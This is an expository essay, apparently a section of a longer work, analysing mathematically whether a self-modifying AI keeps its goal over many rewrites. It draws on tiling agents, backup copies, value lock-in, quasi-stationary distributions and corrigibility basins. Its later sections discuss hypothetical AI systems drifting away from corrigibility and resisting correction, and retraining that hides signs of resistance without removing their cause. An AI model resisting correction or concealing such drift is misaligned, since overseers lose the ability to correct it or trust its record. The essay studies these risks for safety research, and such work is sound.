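Yudkowsky considers statistical testing unsuitable for any rewrite that could cause a catastrophic failure, such as a change to the code that represents or interprets the goal. A calculation that assumes a constant hazard supports his view. To have a 99% chance of keeping its goal through a billion rewrites, a system needs a hazard of at most 10⁻¹¹ per rewrite. Establishing this with 95% confidence would take about 300 billion tests without a failure, and the tests would have to be representative of all future rewrites.

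Mathematical proof carries a different kind of risk, because it is only as reliable as its axioms. If the axioms are true, every rewrite that the system proves safe is safe. So if there is a 2% chance that the axioms are wrong, and nothing else can fail, the goal survives any number of rewrites with probability at least 98%. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine likewise changes itself only after proving that the change is beneficial. Yudkowsky expects proofs to be feasible at least in the early stages, when self-modification happens inside a computer chip, where events are almost perfectly predictable.

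#### Tiling agents and the Löbian obstacle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff study *tiling agents*, which approve building successors very similar to themselves, including in their goals. The pattern then repeats from one generation to the next, like tiles on a floor.

A parent that relies on proofs cannot check in advance every action its successor will take, since the successor will face situations the parent has not foreseen. It therefore needs a general reason to trust the successor, namely that whatever the successor proves is true. If both use the same formal system, the parent has to trust all proofs in its own system. Löb's theorem makes this impossible, because if such a system can prove "if A is provable, then A is true", it can already prove A. A system that could prove this implication for every statement A could prove everything, including falsehoods.

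This is the *Löbian obstacle*. A parent can still trust a successor that reasons from weaker axioms, but the axioms then get weaker with each generation, and a line of agents that starts with finitely many extra axioms will run out of them. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* describes technical workarounds for agents that use pure logic, but leaves open how to extend them properly to agents that reason with probabilities or have limited computing power. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) reports that some proof-based agents can tile when they can prove certain basic properties of their environment.

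Yudkowsky accepts that these agents are very unlike any realistic AI. He compares the work to describing how to play perfect chess with infinite computing power. Giving that description is far from building a chess computer, but someone who can't give it is confused about chess. The comparison supports studying the problem, but it does not show that real systems will use such proofs.

#### Demski's results on trust

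Löb's theorem does not apply in the same way to agents that reason with probabilities. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, use this to prove some first tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility. They define a set of properties as tiling if an agent with those properties is not motivated to change them. The agents follow *updateless decision theory*, which means they choose the action they would have wanted to commit to before receiving their present observations.

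In one version of the theory, the agent chooses its complete policy in a single calculation. Demski and colleagues assume that the agent's success depends only on its outward actions, not on how it chooses them. Every policy that involves self-modification then has the same expected utility as one that produces the same outward actions without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. But because this agent plans everything at once, it never has to trust a later self whose decisions it cannot predict.

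The other version decides each case separately, and its proof needs stronger assumptions. Each self-modification may change only one other decision and may not trigger further modifications. The agent must also know its own decision rule, and it must value its future best choice at least as highly as if it already knew which choice that was. Demski and colleagues compare this last assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, and they regard it as a weakness of the proof.

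The theorems remove one source of hazard, the wish to change. They don't rule out changes the agent is indifferent to, and they don't cover accidents or mistakes in its calculations. A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience*, relaxes the assumption about valuing future choices by allowing a gap that vanishes on average as the agent learns. This is a weaker requirement than a finite sum, because a gap that shrinks like 1/t vanishes on average but has an infinite sum.

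### Shrinking hazards, repairs and shared flaws

In online discussions of Yudkowsky's argument, one commenter gave the series 0.01, 0.001, 0.0001 and so on to show that the hazard need not be zero at any step. Another asked why independent hazards should fall like this. One suggested answer is that a system can check each rewrite more thoroughly as its computing power grows, but the commenter who offered it added that a system might just as well accept a hazard of 10⁻¹⁰ at every rewrite to save computing power. Its chance of keeping the goal would then be 90% after a billion rewrites and 0.005% after a hundred billion.

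Others disagreed about whether a self-modifying system would repair its errors. The fourth or tenth generation might find a bug that the original designers missed. But if the bug is in the part that judges modifications, the system may reject good changes and introduce more bugs. Repairs also need something that steers them towards the original goal. A damaged system may have good reasons to become more competent, whatever its goal, but it has no particular reason to return to a goal it no longer has, even if it knows exactly what its designers intended.

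Repair reduces the hazard of permanent loss but removes it only if every error is repairable. Suppose each rewrite has a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting the goal, and later versions soon repair 99.9% of these corruptions. The remaining 0.1% are permanent, so the hazard of permanent loss is one in a billion per rewrite, as in the first row of the table.

A further objection is that the failures may not be independent, because they may all come from a flaw in the original design. Suppose the design has a 10% chance of containing a flaw that corrupts the goal in one rewrite out of ten, and the hazard is zero if the flaw is absent. The average hazard at the first rewrite is then 1%. After 50 rewrites without a failure, the design is almost certainly sound, and the hazard is about 0.006%. The goal lasts forever with probability 90%, even though an observer could never be certain that the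 next rewrite is safe.

This reasoning requires a positive probability that the design has no flaw, or at least that its hazards have a finite sum. If the hazard is constant but unknown, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely, the probability of surviving n rewrites is 1/(n + 1), which tends to zero. Given survival so far, the hazard at rewrite t is 1/(t + 1). It falls as evidence accumulates, but too slowly for the hazards to have a finite sum.

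Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, suggested designing the system so that failures depend on each other and every step towards failure is balanced by an equally likely step away from it. Benja Fallenstein, who worked on tiling agents with Soares, worked out the mathematics. Let X be a score between 0 and 1 that measures how secure the goal is, with X = 0 once the goal is lost for good. If no rewrite lowers X on average, the argument behind the test for transience applies to 1 − X, and the chance of ever losing the goal is at most the initial value of 1 − X. A system that starts with X = 0.95 therefore has at least a 95% chance of keeping its goal forever.

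The probability h(x) of keeping the goal forever, from the previous section, is one such score. Fallenstein objected that the condition seems to restate the problem and gives no method for meeting it. Steinhardt replied that it suggests a rule under which a system takes a risk only if it expects to learn enough to reduce later risks. Yudkowsky asked where the necessary statistical guarantees would come from, since a test result may no longer hold when circumstances change. Nobody in the discussion proposed a way to measure X for a real system.

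### How much hazard a nearly perfect agent accepts

Tětek and colleagues prove that an agent that discounts the future by a factor γ per step, and whose choices are within ε of the best, can lose much more than ε later. This gives some support to the worry that a system might settle for a fixed hazard.

The theorem limits only the average loss, so the loss in a particular run can be much larger. An agent might adopt a policy that works well unless it makes one rare observation, after which it fails forever. If that observation has probability ε(1 − γ), the average loss is at most ε, because no agent can lose more than 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the agent may accept a one in 10,000 risk of losing everything.

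A constant hazard is also compatible with near-perfect choices. Suppose that the agent gains one unit of utility per step while it has its goal and nothing afterwards, and that each rewrite destroys the goal with probability h. Its expected utility is

1/(1 − γ(1 − h)),

compared with 1/(1 − γ) if there is no hazard. With γ = 0.99 and a hazard of one in a million, the difference is just under 0.01 out of 100. As long as the agent has its goal, its choices are within 0.01 of the best possible. Yet it has only a 37% chance of keeping the goal for a million rewrites, and a 0.005% chance for ten million.

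An agent that cares more about the distant future has to be more careful. With γ = 0.9999 and the same ε, the highest constant hazard it can accept is about one in ten billion. But any agent that discounts the future and tolerates some fixed shortfall can accept a constant positive hazard, and if it does, it will almost certainly lose its goal eventually.

This calculation, like the theorem, shows only what such an agent could do. Tětek and colleagues suspect that losses would grow similarly in many models of limited rationality that are more realistic, but they leave analyzing random errors to future work.

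### Backup copies

Copying offers a way to make a hazard shrink. In *Indefinite survival through backup copies* (2012), Sandberg and Armstrong consider anything that can be copied, such as a person or a piece of information. Each copy has a probability μ of being destroyed in each period, independently of the others, and surviving copies quickly replace the lost ones. With N(t) copies in period t, all of them perish in that period with probability μ to the power of N(t). The chance of surviving for ever is therefore the product of

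1 − μᴺ⁽ᵗ⁾

over all periods. If the number of copies stays constant, so does the hazard, and everything is eventually lost. If one copy is added in every period, the hazards are μ, μ², μ³ and so on, which have a finite sum.

Much slower growth is also enough. Suppose that N(t) grows like the logarithm of t to some base a, where a is greater than 1 but less than 1/μ. By the rules for logarithms,

μ^(logₐ t) = t^(logₐ μ),

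and the exponent on the right is below −1 because a is less than 1/μ. Hazards that fall like such a power of t have a finite sum. Rounding the number of copies to a whole number changes each hazard by at most a constant factor, so the sum remains finite.

For example, suppose each copy has a 10% chance of destruction per period. We start with two copies and add two more after 10 periods, 100 periods, 1,000 periods and so on. The chance of surviving for ever is about 90%, even though there are only 20 copies after a billion periods. If we add only one copy each time, every tenfold increase in time brings another 9% risk of losing everything. The chance of survival is then about 44% after a billion periods and tends to zero. The number of copies grows logarithmically in both cases, so whether the system has a chance of surviving for ever depends on how fast that growth is.

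If the risk to a single copy falls over time, fewer copies are needed. Sandberg and Armstrong point out that when this risk is proportional to 1/t, one extra copy is enough, because the chance of losing both in the same period is proportional to 1/t².

The main limit is that copies may fail together. If a share r of the copies always survive or fail together and the rest are independent, survival requires roughly 1/(1 − r) times as many copies, so the required number still grows logarithmically. A risk that destroys all copies at once is a much bigger problem. If it has a constant probability of one in a million per period, the chance of surviving a million periods is at most 37%, however many copies there are. Sandberg and Armstrong expect such common risks to dominate in practice. One such risk is a fault in the system that detects and replaces lost copies. They suggest keeping several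 independent replacement systems and increasing their number logarithmically too, but this does not help against external events that affect everything, such as matter becoming too unstable to store information.

Every exact copy of a self-modifying AI system shares any flaw in its design, so a thousand copies that misjudge the same kind of rewrite give no more protection against that error than one. Backups protect a goal only if some process compares the running systems with them and restores the original. Copies that keep rewriting themselves separately become a branching population and no longer serve as backups.

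### Preserving values for a trillion years

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that advanced AI would make it possible to preserve a detailed set of values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. They assume AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. They claim only that a sufficiently powerful institution could preserve its values this long, and don't predict that anyone will.

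The first part of their case is that a computer can correct small errors in stored information completely before they accumulate, because digital data consist of separate symbols. The simplest method is to store each bit several times and regularly reset all its copies to the majority value. Running each part of a computation on several pieces of hardware can correct errors in the same way. To keep the total chance of error constant, the amount of hardware per operation has to grow only like the logarithm of the number of operations.

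A calculation cited in *AGI and Lock-in* estimates the cost of storing one petabyte (8 × 10¹⁵ bits) for a billion years. It assumes that each stored bit flips with probability 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ per day, a rate reported for ordinary computer memory, and that a daily reset restores each bit to the majority value.

- With one copy of each bit, a given bit has only a 0.4% chance of lasting a billion years without a flip.
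- With three copies, an error requires two flips on the same day. The chance of this is about 2 in 10 billion for each bit, which still leaves about two million errors in the petabyte.
- With five copies, an error requires three flips on the same day, and the whole petabyte survives without error with a probability of about 99.99%.

Surviving larger accidents, such as an earthquake that destroys a data centre, requires copies in different places. Suppose each of five sites has a 0.1% chance of failing on any day, and operators restore a failed site within a day. The probability that all five fail on the same day is 10⁻¹⁵. Over the 365 billion days in a billion years, the chance that this never happens is about 99.96%. Storing five copies of each bit at each of the five sites takes 25 petabytes in total, which is affordable if only a few essential files need this protection.

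Both hazards are constant, so the data would not last for ever. Five sites would fail together once in 2.7 trillion years on average, and would have about a 69% chance of surviving a trillion years. A sixth site would raise this chance to 99.96%. Each additional site makes the expected lifetime a thousand times longer, which is why the number of copies in Sandberg and Armstrong's result needs to grow only logarithmically. These figures hold only if errors are independent and a civilisation keeps supplying power and new hardware.

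#### Preventing changes in interpretation

Copying a goal perfectly is not enough to preserve it if the system using it changes. Finnveden and colleagues point out that error correction ensures that a program runs correctly, but does not prevent unwanted changes that result from running it correctly. An AI system has to learn new facts, and this may change its goals if they are not cleanly separated from the rest of its thinking. The concepts used to express a goal may also change in meaning.

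They propose storing the values as one or more complete AI minds, which could judge situations that no written rule foresaw. For an important decision, the institution would start a fresh copy of the original mind, tell it only what it needs to know, and then shut it down. Any changes the copy underwent while learning would be lost when it shut down. Several copies could hear the same arguments in different orders to test whether order affects their verdict. Less informed systems could supervise more informed ones, and operators could frequently reset systems that do routine work to a tested state.

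Majority votes reduce the effect of random changes. If each of five systems independently has a 1% chance of misjudging a case, a majority will misjudge only about one case in 100,000. Voting does not help if the same argument misleads all five. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the institution could keep its systems away from such arguments, and in the extreme stop all philosophical or technological progress. This might keep its values stable, but it would prevent the institution from discovering that those values were wrong. Without new technology, it might also be unable to leave Earth before the planet becomes uninhabitable.

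Finnveden and colleagues think the case for storing information is solid, but they are less certain that AI systems could be kept aligned with it, because they cannot rule out every source of change. They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, which a completely stagnant civilisation could achieve. Leaving aside encounters with aliens, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years.

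### Errors that copying does not correct

Forrest Landry, a systems theorist and philosopher of design, and Remmelt Ellen, who has presented Landry's arguments to AI safety researchers, reject this confidence. In *The Control Problem: Unsolved or Unsolvable?*, Ellen argues that there may be no way to control the long-run effects of AI systems that learn and maintain themselves. Part of the argument is that errors become harder to define as one moves from bits to programs to learned behaviour. Redundant copies can correct a flipped bit, and checksums can detect a damaged message, but neither can reveal that a correctly transmitted program is malicious. Virus scanners can catch some malicious programs but cannot tell whether a neural network has learned a hidden response to an unusual input.

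The argument also covers a system's effects on the world. To predict what one piece of code will do in its surroundings, a system needs many other pieces of code, which have effects of their own. According to Ellen, the number of possible interactions grows at least exponentially as components are added, so greater capability does not solve the problem. Checking also takes time, and a harmful effect may spread before the system detects it. Changes that happen to help the machinery persist would tend to accumulate. According to a summary by a commenter on *The Control Problem*, the key claim is that machines have different environmental needs from humans, so such changes could make the world unliveable for people.

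One critic replied that a capable AI system with the right goals would foresee this danger and design a successor with enough error correction to remain essentially uncorrupted until the end of the universe. Ellen answered that this assumes the ability that is in doubt. Another critic suggested dividing control among several largely independent agents, so that the others could contain any that failed. Ellen objected that the boundaries between agents in a connected network are unclear and that one part may take over another, so their failures are no longer independent, just as backup copies exposed to a common risk can fail together.

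The second critic also pointed out that one can reason about a system without simulating it. For example, a proof that a sorting program works covers infinitely many inputs that nobody has tried. This is a good answer to the claim that a system must track every interaction. But a proof about a program's effects on the outside world needs assumptions about that world, and these may be wrong.

Part of Ellen's argument is that a system may cause harm it failed to predict even if it keeps exactly the same goal. The goal map then gives the same output throughout, although the outcome is bad for the people who chose the goal.

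Ellen's argument gives reasons to think that the hazard of losing the goal never reaches zero. To show that the goal must be lost, it would also have to show that the hazards have an infinite sum, for example because some fixed minimum remains at every rewrite however much checking the system does. *The Control Problem* does not include a formal proof of this, and Ellen's later entry *Limits to Control* (2025) describes finding and verifying such limits as the aim of a field of research. Finnveden and colleagues have numbers for flipped bits and failed data centres, but not for the chance that a correctly stored mind comes to interpret its values differently. The product formula cannot settle the dispute without an estimate of that chance and of how it changes from one rewrite to the next.

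## What can be said about a goal that has lasted so far but will fail in the end?

If the hazards have an infinite sum, every system eventually loses its goal, but the systems that still have it may look stable. Similarly, an isolated biological population is certain to die out but can keep a steady size for many generations. Biologists study such a population on the condition that it has not died out yet, and the same theory applies to goals.

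### Quasi-stationary distributions

We treat the first loss of the goal as the end of the process, so all designs without the goal form a single absorbing state. A *quasi-stationary distribution* ν assigns a probability to each design that still has the goal. If a system's first design is drawn from ν, then for every n, its design after n rewrites also has distribution ν, given that the system still has its goal.

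From such a start, the time to failure is geometric. Let θ be the probability that the goal survives the first rewrite. If it does, the design again has distribution ν, so the goal survives the second rewrite with the same probability θ, and so on. The probability of keeping the goal for n rewrites is therefore θⁿ, the hazard is always 1 − θ, and the mean life is 1/(1 − θ) rewrites. In terms of the transition kernel, ν satisfies

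Σₓ ν(x) P(x, y) = θ ν(y)

for every design y with the goal. With θ = 1 this would be the equation for a stationary distribution.

A real system starts from one particular design rather than from ν. Suppose that many systems start from the same design, and consider only those that still have the goal after n rewrites. If the mix of designs among them approaches the same limit as n grows, whatever the starting design, mathematicians call that limit the *Yaglom limit*, after Yaglom, who published a theorem about shrinking populations in 1947. Méléard and Villemonais (2011), in *Quasi-stationary distributions and population processes*, prove that any such limit is a quasi-stationary distribution and that the hazard tends to the constant 1 − θ. They connect this with an observation from demography that human death rates rise less steeply at very advanced ages and may level off.

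### An example with a robust and a fragile design

Suppose only two designs have the goal, one robust and one fragile. The robust design stays robust with probability 0.98 and becomes fragile with probability 0.02. The fragile design becomes robust with probability 0.5, stays fragile with probability 0.4 and loses the goal with probability 0.1.

Let f be the share of fragile designs among the systems that still have the goal. One rewrite later, a fraction 1 − 0.1f of these systems still has it, and a fraction 0.02(1 − f) + 0.4f has it and is fragile. If the share is to stay the same, then

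f = (0.02 + 0.38f) / (1 − 0.1f),

which simplifies to f² − 6.2f + 0.2 = 0. The only solution between 0 and 1 is f = 0.0324. The surviving systems are therefore 96.8% robust and 3.2% fragile. Only fragile systems can fail, so the hazard is 0.1 × 0.0324, or about 0.0032 per rewrite, and the mean life is about 308 rewrites.

The survivors approach this mix quickly. If all systems start robust, the fragile share among the survivors is 2% after one rewrite, 2.8% after two and 3.2% after five. Of a million such systems, about 726,000 still have the goal after 100 rewrites, 39,000 after 1,000 and 59 after 3,000. At each of these times, on average 96.8% of the survivors are robust. Someone who examined only the survivors would see no deterioration, even though all the systems eventually fail.

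For any finite set of designs with the goal, a unique quasi-stationary distribution exists if every design can reach every other without losing the goal. If the chain is also aperiodic before it fails, this distribution is the Yaglom limit. The limit may not matter in practice, because a system can fail before the distribution of surviving systems gets close to it. Méléard and Villemonais calculate this for a population of at most 100 members, each reproducing at rate 1.1 and dying at rate 1. Once the population has settled near its maximum size, it survives for about 17,000 units of time on average. But if it starts with a single member, it has a 91% chance of dying out before the distribution of surviving populations gets close to the Yaglom limit.

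### Infinite design spaces

With infinitely many designs, there may be no quasi-stationary distribution. Ben-Ari and Jiang (2024), in *Representation and Characterization of Quasistationary Distributions for Markov Chains*, give a simple example. Suppose that each rewrite destroys the goal with probability 1%, whatever the design, and that the designs otherwise follow some irreducible chain. Survival is then independent of the design, so the survivors have the same mix of designs as the chain would have without failures. This mix can stay constant only if the chain is positive recurrent. If the programs grow without limit, the survivors' programs keep getting longer, even though the hazard stays at 1%.

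In another case, the hazard falls towards zero. This happens in the earlier system, which loses its goal when it has no safeguards left, if each rewrite adds or removes one safeguard with equal probability. Starting with one safeguard, the system survives n rewrites with a probability of about 0.8/√n, and the hazard at rewrite n is about 1/(2n) on average. A quasi-stationary distribution would give positive probability to having one safeguard, so the probability of surviving n rewrites from there would be at most a constant times θⁿ for some θ below 1. Since 0.8/√n shrinks more slowly than any such bound, no quasi-stationary distribution exists. *Fleming-Viot particle system driven by a random walk on ℕ* (2014) states that a continuous-time version has a quasi-stationary distribution only if downward moves are more frequent than upward moves. After 10,000 rewrites, the surviving systems have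 about 125 safeguards on average, and this number keeps growing.

#### Many quasi-stationary distributions

Suppose the up-and-down walk now ends when it reaches 0. If removing a safeguard is more likely than adding one, the walk has infinitely many quasi-stationary distributions. For example, let the probability of adding a safeguard be p = 0.4 and the probability of removing one be q = 0.6.

To find the distributions, try ν(k) proportional to rᵏ − sᵏ, where rs = p/q = 2/3. This solves the equation above with

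θ = p/r + qr,

for any r below 1 and above √(p/q), which is about 0.816. As r falls to 0.816, s rises to the same value, and ν(k) becomes proportional to k × 0.816ᵏ. This limiting case is the *minimal* quasi-stationary distribution, and its survival factor θ is 2√(pq), or about 0.98. The most common number of safeguards is five. About 3.4% of the systems have only one left, and 60% of these lose it at the next rewrite, which gives a hazard of 2%.

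| r | Average number of safeguards | Hazard per rewrite | Mean life in rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.816 (minimal) | 9.9 | 2.0% | 49 |
| 0.9 | 12.9 | 1.6% | 64 |
| 0.99 | 102 | 0.2% | 510 |

Which distribution the survivors approach depends on how many safeguards the systems had at the start. *Domains of attraction of quasi-stationary distributions for an absorbed random walk* (Pollett, 2026) proves this for a continuous-time version of the walk. If the starting number has an upper limit, the survivors approach the minimal distribution. If the starting probabilities of very large numbers shrink by a factor r above 0.816 from each number to the next, the survivors approach the distribution with that r. When every rewrite changes the number by exactly one, systems that start with the same number switch together between odd and even numbers, so their distribution keeps alternating. It settles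 if a fixed share of rewrites leaves the number unchanged.

The case r = 0.9 shows why. Suppose the starting number is k with probability 0.1 × 0.9ᵏ⁻¹. This distribution is a mixture of two others. The first, with weight 68%, is the quasi-stationary distribution for r = 0.9, from which the probability of survival is multiplied by 0.984 at each rewrite. The second, with weight 32%, gives much less probability to large numbers, and the probability of surviving n rewrites from it is at most a constant times 0.98ⁿ. After enough rewrites, almost all survivors therefore come from the first distribution.

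The steady hazard among survivors therefore depends on the initial mix of systems as well as on the transition kernel. Two groups with the same kernel can settle at different hazards, 2.0% and 1.6%, because one group started with more systems that had a great many safeguards.

### When the survivors have a single limit

Champagnat and Villemonais (2014), in *Exponential convergence to quasi-stationary distribution and Q-process*, give two conditions that together rule out this dependence on the start. They require a probability distribution μ over designs and positive constants c₁ and c₂ such that:

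- After some fixed number m of rewrites, a surviving system has each design y with probability at least c₁μ(y), whatever its first design was.
- For every n, a system that starts from μ is at least c₂ times as likely to survive n rewrites as a system that starts from any other design.

The first condition makes a survivor partly forget its start within a limited time. The second ensures that no starting design has such a large advantage that its descendants eventually make up almost all of the survivors. If both hold, there is exactly one quasi-stationary distribution. After n rewrites, the probabilities of the survivors' designs differ from it by at most

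2(1 − c₁c₂)ⁿᐟᵐ

in total, with n/m rounded down. Conversely, if the survivors approach a single limit at such a rate from every start, both conditions must hold.

In the example with two designs, both conditions hold with m = 1, c₁ = 0.576 and c₂ = 0.994. After ten rewrites, the fragile share is therefore within about 0.02 percentage points of its limit, whatever the first design was.

The walk with p = 0.4 violates the first condition. For any fixed m, a system that starts with far more than m safeguards still has almost all of them after m rewrites, so its state still depends strongly on where it started. Champagnat and Villemonais show that for continuous-time processes that move up or down by one, the conditions hold if the process "comes down from infinity", meaning that the average time to reach 0 stays below a single bound for every starting level. This can happen if, for example,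 safeguards interfere with one another, so that a system with more of them loses them much faster.

Regular resets have a similar effect. Suppose that each rewrite has a 5% chance of restoring the original design and at most a 1% chance of losing the goal, whatever the current design. The first condition holds with c₁ = 0.05, because a survivor has at least a 5% chance of having just been reset. The second holds with c₂ = 0.8, because a safer design's advantage lasts only until the next reset, and resets are at least five times as frequent as failures. The survivors then approach a single mix of designs, whatever the other rewrites do, even if there are infinitely many designs.

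### Surviving so far and surviving for ever

A quasi-stationary distribution describes systems that have kept their goal so far, including some that are about to lose it. The *Q-process* describes how a system would behave if it were going to keep its goal forever. Since this has probability zero, mathematicians condition on the system keeping its goal for n more rewrites, then take the limit as n grows without bound.

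Champagnat and Villemonais show that under their two conditions the Q-process exists and is itself a Markov chain. Its transition kernel is

P(x, y) η(y) / (θ η(x)),

where η(x) compares the long-run survival chances of a system that starts from x with those of a system that starts from ν. With the two designs, η is 1.005 for the robust design and 0.842 for the fragile one. In the Q-process, a robust design becomes fragile with probability 1.7% instead of 2%, a fragile one recovers with probability 60% instead of 50%, and neither ever loses the goal. The fragile share is 2.7% in the long run, compared with 3.2% among systems that have merely survived so far.

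For the walk with p = 0.4, the two kinds of conditioning give completely different pictures. Among systems that have survived so far from a fixed start, the average number of safeguards settles at about ten. Pollett's calculation implies that a system conditioned to survive for ever moves up from k safeguards with probability

1/2 + 1/(2k).

Conditioning the system on its goal surviving to ever later times gives, in the limit, a process whose mean step from k safeguards is 1/k. By Lamperti's result, this is large enough to make the process transient, so its number of safeguards grows without limit, even though the actual system is more likely to remove a safeguard than to add one.

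If a system has kept its goal for 10,000 rewrites, its survival supports only the prediction that it has about ten safeguards and will lose its goal within another 49 rewrites on average. It doesn't make it likely that the system's safeguards are accumulating, even though they would have to accumulate in a system that kept its goal forever.

Champagnat and Villemonais (2016) prove a converse result in *Uniform convergence to the Q-process*. Suppose the surviving systems converge to a Q-process and the Q-process converges to a stationary distribution, both at rates that do not depend on the starting state. Then the quasi-stationary distribution is unique.

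### Corrigibility as a basin of attraction

An AI system is *corrigible* if it accepts correction and does not interfere when people try to modify it or switch it off. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has argued that corrigibility has a basin of attraction, meaning that a system that starts close enough to being corrigible will become more so. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* quotes his reasoning that a corrigible system wants its successors to share its overseer's preferences, even if it does not yet share them perfectly itself, because it knows that the overseer would like its remaining errors to shrink. He compares a series of such systems to people walking along the bottom of a ravine rather than along a balance beam, as long as they do not jump to a completely different part of the landscape.

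In Markov chain terms, the strongest version of this claim would be that the corrigible designs form a closed set. The image of a ravine suggests a weaker version, in which errors tend to shrink but can also grow. If the probability of a series of unlucky rewrites leading out of the basin is at least some fixed positive number from every design inside it, the system is certain to leave eventually, and the claim is then about how long that takes.

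The up-and-down walk in its original form, which does not end at 0, gives a simple model. Let the level be the system's distance from perfect corrigibility. The basin ends at distance N, where the system starts to resist correction. Let tₖ be the average time to get from level k to level k + 1 for the first time. The system moves up at once with probability p. Otherwise it has to return from level k − 1 first, so

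tₖ = 1 + q(tₖ₋₁ + tₖ), with t₀ = 1/p.

Solving this and adding up the times from level 0 to level N − 1 gives an average exit time of

q/(q − p)² × ((q/p)ᴺ − 1) − N/(q − p).

With p = 0.4, this is 15(1.5ᴺ − 1) − 5N, or about 800 rewrites for N = 10 and 9.6 billion for N = 50. At one rewrite per second, they would take about 13 minutes and 300 years, respectively.

Until a system with N = 50 leaves the basin, it has almost exactly the stationary distribution of the walk without an edge, so it is nearly always close to the centre. Mathematicians and physicists call this behaviour *metastable*: the process quickly settles into a pattern that looks permanent, then leaves it after a much longer time. Christiano's claim could therefore be right in practice even if every system eventually leaves the basin, but this depends on numbers that nobody has measured.

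#### What makes a basin shallow

The exit time depends very strongly on the pull towards the centre as well as on the distance to the edge.

| Probability of moving outward | Average exit time for N = 10 | Average exit time for N = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 800 | 9.6 billion |
| 0.45 | 254 | 1.25 million |
| 0.49 | 127 | 5,600 |
| 0.50 | 110 | 2,550 |

With no pull, the exit time grows as the square of the distance. With a constant pull, it grows exponentially with the distance, but a small change in the pull can shorten the exit time by a factor of thousands.

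A pull that fades with distance gives much less protection far from the centre than a constant one. In the earlier walk with c = −1, the probability of moving outward from level k is 1/2 − 1/(2k) for k ≥ 2. This walk takes 1,058 rewrites on average to reach distance 10, slightly more than with a constant p of 0.4, but only about 143,000 to reach distance 50, compared with 9.6 billion for the constant p. A fading pull is plausible for corrigibility, because the pull comes from the system's own willingness to help with corrections, and a less corrigible system may help less.

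Large jumps also shorten the exit time. If each rewrite has a one-in-a-million chance of taking the system straight out of the basin, the average exit time is at most a million rewrites, however deep the basin is. Christiano's exception for jumps to another part of the landscape may therefore matter more than any other factor.

Finally, the pull has to act in every direction the system can change in. Suppose a system can drift away from corrigibility in 20 directions, and each rewrite moves it one step out or back in each. If 19 directions have p = 0.4 and one has p = 0.5, the system leaves a basin with N = 50 after about 2,550 rewrites on average, almost always in the direction with no pull.

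#### The objection from hidden errors

*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* argues that such unprotected directions exist. Its main example is a cargo ship that engineers can test only on a lake, although it must survive ocean storms after ten years of wear. Testing soon reveals leaks and poor handling, which the engineers fix. But the lake never stresses the ship as much as a storm would, so the remaining weaknesses stay hidden. To deal with them, the engineers need a good theory of how the ocean differs from the lake.

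The post predicts the same for AI. Developers test a system while it has little control over its situation and has not thought much about improving itself. After it has helped with ten large research projects and redesigned parts of itself, it may find that it no longer endorses the habits that made it look corrigible. It can't easily warn the developers in advance, because it too can only guess how it will change. Fixes are also unreliable, because training against an observed behaviour may remove the behaviour but not its cause.

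In the comments, one reader who had earlier argued for a version of the basin idea agreed that "there really isn't much of a basin". A second reader asked why a system couldn't notice and report a developing problem. The post's author accepted that this could work for gradual changes, but expected most changes of this kind to be abrupt. The second reader replied that people often lose their religious faith in stages and have doubts long before they change their minds.

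The objection makes a convincing case that correction can only pull a system back from errors that somebody can detect, but it does not establish how quickly undetected errors would grow. The post's conclusion that iterative development is almost guaranteed to fail rests on the author's rough estimate of how many hidden flaws could pass every test, and the post warns that such an estimate is hard to make without bias. Christiano's argument gives a reason to expect some corrective pull, but does not show how strong it is or how far it extends.

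### What a clean record shows

Suppose a system has completed n rewrites without losing its goal. If the hazard were h at every rewrite, the probability of this would be (1 − h)ⁿ, which is below 5% when h is above roughly 3/n (because ln 20 ≈ 3). The hazard is therefore at most about 3/n with 95% confidence, e.g. 0.3% after 1,000 rewrites and 0.0003% after a million.

The bound assumes that the observer would have counted a failure if one had occurred. In the example with the two designs, about 39 of 1,000 systems that start robust still have their goal after 1,000 rewrites. For each of these, the method gives a hazard of at most 0.3%, but the true value is 0.32%. These 39 systems fall within the 5% of cases in which the method can be wrong. But if only the surviving systems can be studied, the method is wrong every time. The correct estimate divides all 961 failures by the roughly 298,000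 rewrites that the 1,000 systems made while they still had the goal, which gives 0.32%.

A clean record also provides little information about the edge of a basin. With p = 0.4, the walk takes about 9,800 rewrites on average to reach level 16. A record of 10,000 rewrites therefore contains almost no observations of the pull between levels 16 and 50, which largely determines the exit time. Even with the fading pull, where the average exit time is 143,000 rewrites, the system has a better than 90% chance of still being in the basin after 10,000. Observing no exit by then hardly helps to distinguish this basin from one that lasts 9.6 billion rewrites on average.

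The bound applies to future rewrites only while the transition kernel stays the same. Suppose the system becomes too complex for its operators to repair easily, so the fragile design's chance of recovery falls from 0.5 to 0.1 and its chance of staying fragile rises to 0.8. A fragile system still has a 0.1 chance of losing its goal at each rewrite, and the robust design behaves as before. But 9.5% of the survivors are now fragile, the hazard is almost 1%, and the mean life falls from 308 rewrites to 105. An estimate based on 1,000 rewrites without a loss before the change would have been less than a third of the new hazard.

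Mathematicians have extended part of the theory to changing kernels. *Q-processes and asymptotic properties of Markov processes* (2018) reports that Champagnat and Villemonais adapted their conditions to this case, and gives further assumptions under which the survivors still approach the same limit wherever they start. Using these results requires knowing how the kernel will change, and past rewrites may give no information about this.

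Developers can also change the record without changing the hazard. The critic of the basin idea expects that a system will show some ambiguous signs of resisting correction, and that its developers will retrain it until the signs disappear, then give it more freedom. If the retraining removes only the signs, the record will stay clean for a while, but the 3/n bound will not apply to the rewrites the system makes with its new freedom.

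## What changes when systems make copies of themselves?

A system that only rewrites itself has one current design, which either has the original goal or has lost it. When systems make copies of themselves, some members of the population may keep the goal while others lose it, and the whole population may die out. Whether the goal lasts then depends on how many successors each system has and how reliably it passes the goal on.

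### Branching processes

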